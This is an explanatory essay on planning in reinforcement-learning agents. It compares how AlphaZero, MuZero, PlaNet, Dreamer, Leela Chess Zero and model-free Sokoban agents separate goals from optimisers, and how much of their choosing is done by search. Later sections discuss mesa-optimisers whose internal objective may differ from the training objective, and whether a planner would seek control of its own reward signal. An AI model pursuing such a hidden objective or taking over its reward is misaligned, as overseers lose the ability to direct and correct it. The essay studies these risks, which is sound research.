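The thermostat has no world model, so an agent can have the split without being model-based. DreamerV3 is model-based without having the split, because it has a world model but doesn't plan with it when it acts.

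Code can be modular even when the agent's goal and optimiser are not split. Programmers typically keep a reinforcement learning agent's reward function in a separate file. In a model-free agent, the training program uses that file, but the finished policy runs without it. MuZero's code also has separate functions for representation, dynamics and prediction, but training adjusts them together, so each function works only with hidden states from the functions it was trained with. Moving the dynamics function from one MuZero agent into another would probably produce nonsense, because the second agent would have learned to encode its hidden states differently.

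### Replacing the goal in each agent

Tree search with known rules and no neural network fits the conditions best. Players can fill a tic-tac-toe board in at most 362,880 orders, so a program can search every continuation to its end. If a programmer changes the rule so that three in a row loses, the same search plays the new game perfectly from the first move. A full search of chess would take far too long, but the program would still contain nothing that training had fitted to a particular goal.

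AlphaZero also has a rule for who has won, and a programmer could reverse it so that delivering checkmate loses. Early in a game, few simulations reach a finished position. Suppose a move has received 100 visits, five of which reached checkmate, and the network estimated the value of the position at 0.8 in the other 95. Under the original rule, the average is (5 × 1 + 95 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.81. Under the reversed rule, the same visits average 0.71, so the move still scores highly. AlphaZero would presumably keep building a winning attack, then avoid delivering mate once it was a move or two away.

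Reversing the sign of the network's estimates as well would not fully fix this, because the network estimates the result of a game between two players both trying to deliver checkmate. Under the new rule, a position's value depends on how the players would play if both were trying to avoid delivering checkmate. The policy network would also still propose moves that suited the old game. AlphaZero therefore meets the first two conditions, but meets the third only near the end of a game.

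A programmer can't change MuZero's goal by editing a rule, because its search relies on trained predictions throughout. Changing the goal would require training a new predictor that reads MuZero's hidden states, and replacing the old value function and policy network.

PlaNet comes closer, because it has neither a value function nor a policy network. Swapping in a new reward predictor, trained on the model's states, would change the next plan at once. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) single out PlaNet in *The LoCA Regret* because, unlike MuZero and Dreamer, it has no obvious elements tied to the agent's past behaviour.

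The same paper describes PETS, a family of agents that also search with a learned model. These agents predict future observations directly instead of working with hidden states, and their designers give them the true reward function. This helps separate the goal from the optimiser, because a programmer can write a new reward function in ordinary code and leave the trained model unchanged. Van Seijen and colleagues count the need for a supplied reward function as a limitation, since in many tasks nobody can provide one.

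DreamerV3 fails the second condition because it uses its reward predictor only in training. Dreamer 4 partly meets the condition. A user can switch it between the 20 tasks it practised, but cannot give it a new one without more training.

A plain language model doesn't compute its training loss when it writes. The nearest thing it has to a goal component is the prompt, the text that states the task. The prompt seems to meet all three conditions quite well, since it influences every token and a user can replace it in seconds. But it works by changing which continuations are probable, and no step in the program ranks outcomes by how well they fulfil it. Anything else training has put into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, stays when the prompt changes.

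| Agent | What encodes the goal | Does the agent use it when acting? | Effect of replacing it without retraining the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive tree search | Rule for who has won | Yes | Perfect play for the new goal, if the game is small enough |
| PETS | Reward function from the designers | Yes | New plans at once, as good as the world model allows |
| PlaNet | Trained reward predictor | Yes | New plans at once, if the new predictor reads the model's states correctly |
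| AlphaZero | Rule for who has won; trained value and policy networks | Yes, but the rule only at finished positions | Right choices near the end of a game, old preferences before that |
| MuZero | Trained reward, value and policy predictions | Yes | No rule to edit; several trained parts would need replacing together |
| DreamerV3 | Reward predictor and critic in training; policy network afterwards | Only the policy network | None from a new reward predictor until further training |
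| Plain language model | No separate component, though the prompt states a task | The prompt, yes | New task, with the same trained tendencies |

Most of these entries follow from how the agents work. Finding out how much of the old goal remains in a trained world model requires experiments.

### How a world model can depend on the goal

A world model that correctly predicts what each action leads to should serve any goal, but MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, values and moves, which depend on the goal.

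Grimm and colleagues set out the theory behind such models in 2020 under the name *value equivalence*. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give its formal definition, which rests on the Bellman equation. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the one-step Bellman update is

$$(\mathcal{T}_{\pi} v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big]$$

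The update averages, over the actions the policy might take, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A learned model has its own $r$ and $p$, and therefore its own update. The model is value-equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if its update equals the true one for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. In the $k$-step version, applying the model's update $k$ times has to give the same result as applying the true update $k$ times.

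As $k$ grows without limit, the choice of $v$ stops mattering, and the model must give the true value function of every policy in $\Pi$. This is *proper value equivalence*. To guarantee that planning with the model finds the best policy, $\Pi$ must contain all deterministic policies, those that always take the same action in the same state. The robot's corridor has three cells where it chooses left or right, so there are eight such policies. The model must get the values right for all eight, including those that make the robot shuttle between two cells for ever.

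Suppose a lamp in the corridor changes between red and green every few steps. Docking earns 10 whatever the colour, so a model without the lamp can be perfectly value-equivalent for every policy that ignores it. The designers then change the task so that docking earns 10 only when the lamp is green. To time its arrival, the robot now needs a model that includes the lamp. Adding a perfect description of the new reward to the old model wouldn't be enough, because its imagined states don't record the colour.

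The Bellman update includes the reward function $r$, so value equivalence is guaranteed only for that reward function. A model can meet the definition exactly and still be useless for another goal. PlaNet and Dreamer train their models to reconstruct images, which encourages the models to represent an object such as a lamp whether or not it affects the reward.

### What MuZero's model learns

Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the model's error, as measured by proper value equivalence. A model with zero loss would therefore be value-equivalent. Jinke He and colleagues tested how close real MuZero agents come to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, 30 on a lunar landing game and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For many sequences of actions, they compared the total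 reward the model predicted with the actual total from the environment.

Predictions a few steps ahead were highly accurate for an agent's own current behaviour, but the errors grew with the number of steps, even within the 5 or 10 steps that training had covered. So the models were not fully value-equivalent, even for the policies that had supplied their data.

He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The error was larger for less likely sequences. They also used each agent's model from one stage of training to evaluate its policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and lunar landing, early models were very inaccurate for the same agents' later policies. This effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because policies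 earn much the same reward over only five steps.

The reward function stayed the same throughout these experiments. But a new goal usually calls for behaviour the agent has never tried, and MuZero's predictions were worst for unfamiliar behaviour, so the goal would be hard to replace even with a perfect new reward predictor.

In a further experiment, He and colleagues removed most of the trained guidance from MuZero's search. They replaced the value network's estimates with random continuations inside the model, and gave every move the same prior so that the policy network no longer favoured any of them. This left a planner, a world model and predicted rewards, which is close to the structure of a wrapper mind. This "free search" worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search with a true simulator. It failed completely in lunar landing and Breakout.

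When the policy network's priors were restored, planning did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and lunar landing, but not in Breakout. Besides saving time, the priors kept the search on paths where the model made smaller errors, at least in tests on Cart Pole. MuZero's planner depends on a policy network that was trained for the old goal, so it cannot simply be detached from that network and given a new goal.

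He and colleagues speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies. They also warn against extending their results to agents whose models have extra training signals, because models that learn to reconstruct observations, for example, might generalise better when data are scarce.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, studied what the hidden states contain. They added a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen, and trained it together with MuZero on 9×9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. Unlike ordinary MuZero training, this directly encouraged the hidden states to keep visual detail, but overall playing strength changed little.

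In the board games, the decoded pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves and were blurred after 20. But when the researchers ran the model forward from the first move of a game, its imagined positions followed the real game quite closely. The Atari models did worse. Small moving objects blurred or disappeared, and in Breakout the decoder failed to show the ball even before the model had imagined a step. The agent could still play Breakout, so the hidden state may have contained the ball's position in a form that the decoder couldn't read.

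The decoded Gomoku searches also contained impossible positions. Some imagined moves put a stone on an occupied point, and others continued the game after one side had won. The pictures of these positions were blurred, but the value estimates remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game, so the information about who had won was not lost.

Guei and colleagues argue that planning can tolerate such a model because the search averages many estimates. In Go, the estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging over several imagined steps reduced the error. Larger searches improved play in both board games, but in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man performance fell when searches reached thousands of simulations. MuZero's Go model may therefore capture enough of the game for the search to plan under a different rule for winning, but the evidence for its Atari models is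 much weaker.

### Changing the reward and watching

A more direct test is to change the goal and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Van Seijen and colleagues designed a procedure for this called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), based on experiments that neuroscientists use to distinguish habitual from deliberate choices in people and animals.

The environment has two exits, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. In phase 1, T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, so the agent learns to head for T1 from almost everywhere. In phase 2, the reward at T1 drops to 1. The experimenters start the agent close to T1, in a zone it can't leave, so it can discover the lower reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment. In phase 3, they let it start anywhere. An agent that combines its old knowledge of the layout with the new reward should head for T2 immediately, while one whose value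 function or policy still reflects the old reward will keep heading for T1 until more experience corrects it.

The score counts how much further training the agent needs:

$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\, \Delta$$

The experimenters test the agent every $\Delta$ training steps, and $f_i$ is the fraction of runs in test $i$ that reach T2 in time. An agent that always failed for 2,000 steps and always succeeded afterwards would have a regret of 2,000.

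On a small grid, a program that learned a table of transitions and rewards and then recomputed the values of all cells had a regret of 0, even when the researchers made it learn ten times more slowly. A program with the same kind of model that updated only the value of its current cell had a regret of about 1,700. Sarsa, a standard model-free method, had a regret of about 14,900.

Changing what the model predicted had a much larger effect. Regret was about 1,700 with a model that predicted one step ahead, about 24,900 with a two-step model and about 34,800 with a five-step model, although the longer predictions had sped up learning when the task didn't change. Where the agent will be two steps after an action depends partly on what it does in between. The multi-step models had learned this behaviour from an agent heading for T1, so their predictions had the old goal built in.

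Van Seijen and colleagues then tested a public reimplementation of MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Sarsa, a model-free agent, had a regret of about 7,300. MuZero's regret was about 2,200 with its best settings and up to about 6,100 with others, and running 100 simulations per step instead of 50 made no substantial difference. MuZero adapted better than Sarsa to a change in the goal, but fell well short of an ideal planner. PlaNet has no score because it could not solve the task. The researchers think the route to the exit, 80 to 120 steps, was too long for it.

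Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They call an agent adaptive if it performs near-optimally in phase 1 and again in phase 2, where it sees only the area around T1. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, an earlier version of DreamerV3, on a simulated two-part arm that has to reach one of two targets, which gave PlaNet a shorter problem. Both agents learned the first task but failed to adapt to the second.

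To find out why, Wan and colleagues examined the trained reward predictors. Both agents learn from a store of past experience. When the store kept its old records, most of them still showed the high reward at T1, and the predictors kept overestimating the reward there. When the researchers emptied the store at the start of phase 2, DreamerV2's predictor learned the new reward at T1 but lost its correct predictions everywhere else. This loss is an example of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network that trains on new data loses what it learned from old data.

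PlaNet and DreamerV2 therefore failed before their planning or imagined practice had a correct goal to work with. LoCA is harder than replacing a component, because the agent has to discover the change, correct its reward predictor and act on the correction. PlaNet's failure does not show how it would behave if an engineer installed a correct new reward predictor, but its structure suggests that its planner would follow the new predictor.

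MuZero has a further difficulty at the planning stage. Wan et al. explain that it stores a target value with each recorded state and trains its value function on these targets. During phase 2, the targets for states far from T1 are still those computed under the old reward, so the value function cannot learn the change there. He et al. used a refinement called "reanalyse", which computes fresh targets by rerunning searches on old records with the latest network.

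A partly changed goal can also be worse than an unchanged one. In another grid experiment by Wan and colleagues, two model-based programs that failed to adapt earned less in phase 2 than Sarsa. Sarsa kept going to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth without reaching either exit. An agent whose components reflect different goals may therefore pursue neither.

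Wan and colleagues did build an agent that adapted, by modifying an older algorithm, linear Dyna. It uses linear functions in place of neural networks, and each new observation affects only a few of its predictions. The version with neural networks failed again. Later work has tried to fix the same weakness. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes removing old records only from the region where new ones arrive, and tests this on PlaNet and DreamerV2. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) divides the environment among several models. Standard PlaNet and Dreamer failed to adapt in its tests too, but agents with partial models learned a reward close to 1 at T1 and kept a reward close to 2 at T2. This suggests that the earlier failures were largely due to how neural networks learn, and could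 be reduced without changing the planner.

### Learning the world before the goal

In LoCA the agent first learns one goal and then has to give it up. Plan2Explore (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by learning about the environment before it has a task. In the classification by He and colleagues, it is one of the methods that plan in order to explore, with the model's uncertainty or prediction error as the reward. Plan2Explore seeks out situations its world model can't yet predict well, so it gathers data that no single goal would have led it to collect.

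Once the world model is trained, the experimenters supply a reward function for a task. Plan2Explore then trains a policy for that task inside the model, as Dreamer does. The adaptation counts as *zero-shot* because the agent takes no further steps in the real environment before it attempts the task, but its policy network still needs training on the new task.

Plan2Explore therefore shows how a world model can be largely independent of any one goal while the agent as a whole still fails the third condition. A planner that searched the same model before each action, using the new reward function directly, would have no policy to retrain.

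### Degrees of separation

The split between goal and optimiser is a matter of degree. Exhaustive search with known rules separates them completely. Among agents with learned models, PETS and V-JEPA 2-AC come closest, since a user can give PETS a new reward function, or V-JEPA 2-AC a new goal image, without retraining the world model. PlaNet is next, because its goal component is a single trained predictor that the planner uses directly. AlphaZero has a separate rule for winning, but for most of a game its choices depend on networks trained using that rule. In MuZero, training for the goal has shaped every learned part, including the world model. DreamerV3 has a separate reward predictor but doesn't use it when choosing actions.

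This order does not rank the agents by ability. At least among these agents, the ones that plan furthest ahead are not the ones that look most like wrapper minds. V-JEPA 2-AC needed intermediate pictures for longer tasks, and PlaNet could not solve Mountain Car. AlphaZero and MuZero can pursue a result dozens of moves away because their value and policy networks have learned so much about how to reach it, but the same training makes their goals hard to replace.

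## How much of the choosing is done by search and how much by the trained network

A program can search for a good decision when a problem arises, or it can use a network that has learned from the answers to many similar problems. AlphaZero and MuZero do both before every move, so we can't tell from their code alone how much of the choosing is done by search. Researchers have measured this by giving the search more time, less time or none, and by examining networks that play well without it.

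### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge brought this distinction into the debate about AI risk in 2022 with Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company where he worked. *Direct optimisation* computes a solution to the present problem by search when the problem arises. *Amortised optimisation* trains a network on many past solutions so that it can produce one without search. In symbols, with direct optimisation on the left:

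$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a} J(s, a) \qquad\qquad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_{i} L\big(f_\phi(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $J(s,a)$ is the score for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and a direct optimiser looks for the best action each time it acts. An amortised optimiser does its optimising during training, which adjusts the weights $\phi$ until the network $f_\phi$ gives roughly the right action $a_i$ for each recorded situation $s_i$, and $L$ measures how far off it is. To act, the program only has to compute $f_\phi(s)$. Training takes a lot of computation but each later use takes little, so the training computation is spread, or amortised, over many decisions.

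A satnav computes every route from its map, while a taxi driver who has worked in a city for years mostly knows the way. If a bridge closes, a satnav with an updated map finds the detour at once, but the driver may head for the bridge out of habit. Drivers can also stop and think. Millidge notes that people rely on habit for familiar tasks or when distracted, and plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

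AlphaZero also combines a direct optimiser, its tree search, with an amortised one, its network. Such hybrids are common because the network greatly reduces the computation that search needs.

Millidge argues that the two kinds of optimiser carry different risks. Given enough computing time, a direct optimiser can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour. A chess program that uses pure tree search needs only the rules and a vast amount of computation to play arbitrarily well, so its earlier games don't limit how well it can play later. An amortised optimiser is limited by how well its network generalises. Millidge expects its behaviour in new situations to stay close to what it learned, and thinks sudden jumps in ability are much less likely. Developers can also shape its behaviour through the training data, whereas with an unbounded direct optimiser they control only the reward function.

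The claim about direct optimisers holds most clearly for a planner that has a correct model and can follow every sequence of actions to its end. MuZero's planner has neither advantage. Its learned predictions may limit how much it gains from more search time, and experiments can measure this effect.

### Giving MuZero more or less time

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero for Go with searches of about a tenth of a second per move, then let the finished agent search for up to ten seconds. Its play kept improving as search time increased, and it matched AlphaZero, whose search uses the real rules. The network's weights stayed fixed during the test, so the whole improvement came from search. The benefit of longer searches in Go also persisted throughout training, consistent with earlier results from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor.

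In Atari games, by contrast, MuZero's average score rose only slightly with longer searches, levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and then fell a little. MuZero still performed well with a single simulation, where it just plays the policy network's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate for Atari than for Go, which would limit what longer searches can find. They also suggest that by the end of training the policy network has learned much of what search would add.

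Search still mattered a great deal while MuZero was learning. For the Atari game Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning, a standard model-free method, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. This agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They also varied the number of simulations per move during training. MuZero learned an effective policy with only six, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, but did much better with more.

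### Where planning helps

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these uses of search. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks: three control tasks with simulated bodies, two Atari games, Minipacman (a simplified Pac-Man), Go on a small 9×9 board, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

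MuZero uses search to produce the policy network's training targets, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions after training. Hamrick and colleagues switched these three uses on and off. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full agent.

| Search behind the training targets | Search chooses actions in training | Search chooses actions in the test | Median score |
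|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step ahead | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

In the median case, an agent that had searched throughout training kept about 90% of its performance when it stopped searching, but results varied widely between tasks. Searching during the test helped a lot only in 9×9 Go and Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. Even in Go and Sokoban, the policy network still learned to play reasonably well when the searches used in training looked only two steps ahead.

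These percentages measure how much worse the agent performs without search, not how much search and the network each contribute to a decision. The policy network that scored 90.3% did most of the choosing in the finished agent, but it had learned much of its policy from the results of millions of searches.

On every task except Go, Hamrick and colleagues also let trained agents search for longer than they had in training. At 625 simulations per step, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual amount of search. The median gain from replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator was only about 2 points.

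Hamrick and colleagues then replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which examines every action in turn instead of concentrating on those the policy network suggests. Performance fell sharply, even with the perfect simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once and pick the one whose result has the highest estimated value. An agent that did this played far worse than the policy network alone. The simulator made no mistakes, so the errors must have been in the value estimates. They think these estimates are least accurate for actions the policy would rarely take, and a planner that picks the highest estimate will often pick an action whose value is overestimated. Concentrating the search on the policy network's suggestions therefore helps avoid these errors as well as those in the world model.

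Search helped little in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. When the agents searched with their learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations, then fell sharply. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but they still scored well below what they would have scored if trained on the new mazes.

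Millidge's claim therefore fits MuZero better in Go than in most of these other tasks. In Go, extra computing time made MuZero play much better than its policy network alone. In the other tasks, the planner's performance depended on how well its trained networks generalised, which is the limit Millidge describes for amortised optimisers.

### Strong chess without search

If a policy network can absorb the benefits of search, an agent might not need to search at all. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play chess without search, using position evaluations by the conventional engine Stockfish. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) write in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that such networks arguably approach grandmaster level.

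Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero. Its policy network chooses each move in a single pass from input to output and is at least as strong as Ruoss and colleagues' network. Jenner and colleagues put the policy network's rating on the chess site Lichess at over 2600.

Both networks learned chess with help from search. One learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which Stockfish produces by searching, and Leela's network learned from the search results of an earlier version of Leela. Both are amortised optimisers that learned from direct ones. We can't tell from their strength how they choose moves. A network might recognise patterns that usually call for a certain move, or it might work out part of the continuation during its single pass.

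### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of such a calculation. Leela's policy network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It keeps a separate list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists in 15 successive layers. Because the lists are separate, the researchers could test which squares mattered to a decision.

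In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because it leads to checkmate, information on h4 should affect the choice, even though no piece moves there until the third move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece removed. Then they ran the puzzle again, but at one layer they replaced the activations for a single square with those from the altered position. If the correct move became much less probable, that square held information the network needed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's output a lot but hardly affected a weaker network, so that simple pattern recognition was less likely to explain the results.

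They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct move. Replacing the activations for the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They left out the altered square and the first move's destination, which matter for obvious reasons. Of the other squares, the one with the largest effect lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

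Information also has to get from the third move's square to the first move's square. Transformers move information between positions through components called *attention heads*, which assign a weight to each pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often gave this connection a large weight. When Jenner and colleagues set this weight, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

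They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activations, to predict the third move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

These results come from positions in which look-ahead was likely. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. They showed that Leela represents the moves of one good line, but did not test whether it compares different lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, and that its look-ahead varies greatly from position to position.

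### When the network overrides its own look-ahead

A network may look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each of Leela's layers straight into its output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. They found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not.

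Repeating Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles showed the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat weaker effects. In 87.3% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead of the solution. Its last layers gave more weight to safe play, which is usually sensible but was wrong here.

To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations just before the last layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The altered network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed, but failed 129 that the original had solved.

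Tree search also corrected the mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. In these positions the search determines the move, because the network alone finds the correct one but then rejects it due to a learned preference for safety.

### Plans inside a model-free agent

Leela's network learned from search results, so it could have picked up look-ahead by imitating a planner. Agents that learn Sokoban without a planner provide a test that avoids this problem. The game requires thinking ahead because a box pushed into a corner can never come out. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free agent for such tasks, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It has no separate world model or planner, but its recurrent network updates its internal state several times before each action. Agents of this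 type have outperformed MuZero in Sokoban.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that such an agent plans: it must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square of the board, and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off that square, and which way. Probes given the agent's internal state did far better than probes given only the board, so the agent represented its own future moves.

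Together, these predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched the paths develop while the agent computed. The agent extended some forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets, and worked on several at once. In one example it began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

To check that the paths affected behaviour, the researchers changed the activations that represented them, and could steer the agent into forming and carrying out plans the researchers had chosen. The agent began to form these internal plans at the same stage of training as it began to benefit from extra computation before acting. In this respect it had come to behave like a direct optimiser, although it was built without a planner.

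Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a recurrent Sokoban network, also trained by model-free reinforcement learning. Some of its weights encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model. The network uses them to extend paths from both ends. It also *backtracks*, as hand-written search procedures can. At an obstacle it produces negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that the network can switch to another path.

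"Model-free" describes how developers build and train a system, and these agents show that the trained network can still contain a model. Plans made inside the network are harder to redirect than PlaNet's, because the network has no separate reward predictor that an engineer could replace.

### Does built-in search stop a network from learning its own?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, anticipated such cases. They call a trained network a *mesa-optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The danger is that this objective may differ from the one used in training. They expect mesa-optimisers to be more likely when an agent faces many different situations, and illustrate this with a simple formula:

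$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \left[ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right]$$

$N$ is the number of situations, each of which needs its own policy. $P$ is the amount of optimisation that training can perform, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. The network itself performs $x$ bits of optimisation in each situation, and training needs $f(x)$ bits to produce a network that can do this. Training divides the remaining $P - f(x)$ bits among the situations.

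Suppose training provides $P$ = 1,000 bits of tuning, and each bit of internal search takes 10 of them. With 5 situations, a network that doesn't search gets 200 bits of tuning for each, while one that relies entirely on search performs 100 bits of search in each, so learned habits are better. With 100 situations, the network that doesn't search gets 10 bits for each and the searching network still performs 100, so search is better.

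Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building search into a system might weaken this pressure, because if a tree search already does much of the optimising, learned search inside the network would add less. This follows from the formula only if we also assume that the built-in search finds much the same improvements as the network's own search would. Without that assumption, adding a fixed amount of built-in search to every situation leaves the best value of $x$ unchanged.

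The Sokoban agents fit the claim, since they learned to plan without a built-in planner. But the studies don't test the claim, because they did not compare these agents with similar ones that had a built-in planner. Leela is harder to reconcile with the claim, because its network was designed to work with tree search and learned to look ahead anyway.

This may be because the networks' training targets come from search, so the more the search discovers by looking ahead, the more a network can reduce its loss by looking ahead too. Built-in search may therefore reduce the network's need to look ahead during play while rewarding it for doing so in training. The claim may hold better for a system like PlaNet, in which a fixed procedure does the searching and the learned reward predictor only scores the results. Hubinger and colleagues had this kind of division in mind, with the network supplying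 the objective and hand-written code doing the optimisation.

Leela's network may also not be a mesa-optimiser. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead along one line, and Cruz found evidence of look-ahead along several, but neither identified an objective that the network uses to compare lines. The Sokoban agent comes closer, because it forms plans and revises those that fail. Millidge accepted that direct optimisers might arise inside amortised ones, but thought that a fixed number of layers and no recurrence would make it hard for powerful ones to form. Leela's network has this design and manages some look-ahead, though far less than a tree search over thousands of positions.

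The trained network is therefore also an optimiser in these systems, and sometimes the main one. Search adds a great deal to every decision in Go, but in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks the trained policy chooses almost as well without it. Even with its tree search switched off, Leela would still be a strong chess player that looks several moves ahead in some positions.

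## Which quantity the planner maximises

A planner can score an imagined future by its true reward or by a trained network's estimate, which may differ from the reward. AI risk researchers disagree about whether a planner that relies on these estimates counts as maximising reward. The answer affects whether the planner would have a reason to take control of its own reward.

### A chess position with four answers

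A planning agent's behaviour might maximise any of four quantities: the true reward function, the reward model's prediction, the value function's estimate, or whatever training has led the policy network to favour. In a well-trained agent, the same action usually maximises all four, but not always. Suppose White has a king on f6 and a pawn on f7, Black has only a king on h7, and White is to move.

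Promoting the pawn to a queen is nearly always right in chess, but here it leads to a draw by stalemate, because Black is not in check and has no legal move. Promoting to a rook wins, because Black's king must go to h6 and the rook then gives checkmate on h8. White can also win more slowly by moving the king to e7 and promoting on the next move.

Suppose a chess program has all four components. Its reward model learned from many checkmates and few stalemates, so it scores almost any trapped king as a win.

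| Move | True result with best play | Reward model's prediction for this move | Value function's estimate after it | Policy network's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote to a queen | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 90% |
| Promote to a rook | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 3% |
| King to e7 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 7% |

The true reward function gives the rook move and the king move the same score, since a slow win counts as much as a fast one. The value function scores the king move slightly higher. The reward model and the policy network both rank the queen move highest, even though it gives up the win.

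With these priors and the selection formula given earlier, AlphaZero's first 12 simulations would follow the queen promotion, and each would return 0, because the rules score stalemate as a draw. The thirteenth would try the king move and return 0.95, and most of the later ones would follow it too. AlphaZero would win, although its policy network favours the drawing move. A planner that relied on the faulty reward model would promote the queen and score the stalemate as a win, and further search would not correct the error.

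### The dispute over reward as the target

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that "reward is not the optimization target". He disputed the assumption that reinforcement learning by definition produces agents that seek their own reward signal. He uses "reward optimiser" to mean an agent that reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one of them.

His argument starts from what reward does in training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, each action changes the policy network's weights by

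$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction to move the weights to make action $a$ more probable in state $s$. The return $G$ and the learning rate $\alpha$ scale the step, so a return of 10 moves the weights five times as far as a return of 2. The formula does not require the trained network to represent or predict $G$.

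Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever computations led to the binning, such as recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin. If the robot later learns that the button exists, Turner sees no reason why it should want the button pressed, since training never reinforced decisions aimed at the button. Reward and binned rubbish always came together in this training, so it selected for an agent that cares about binning rubbish as strongly as for one that cares about reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success, but most people don't pursue that above everything else.

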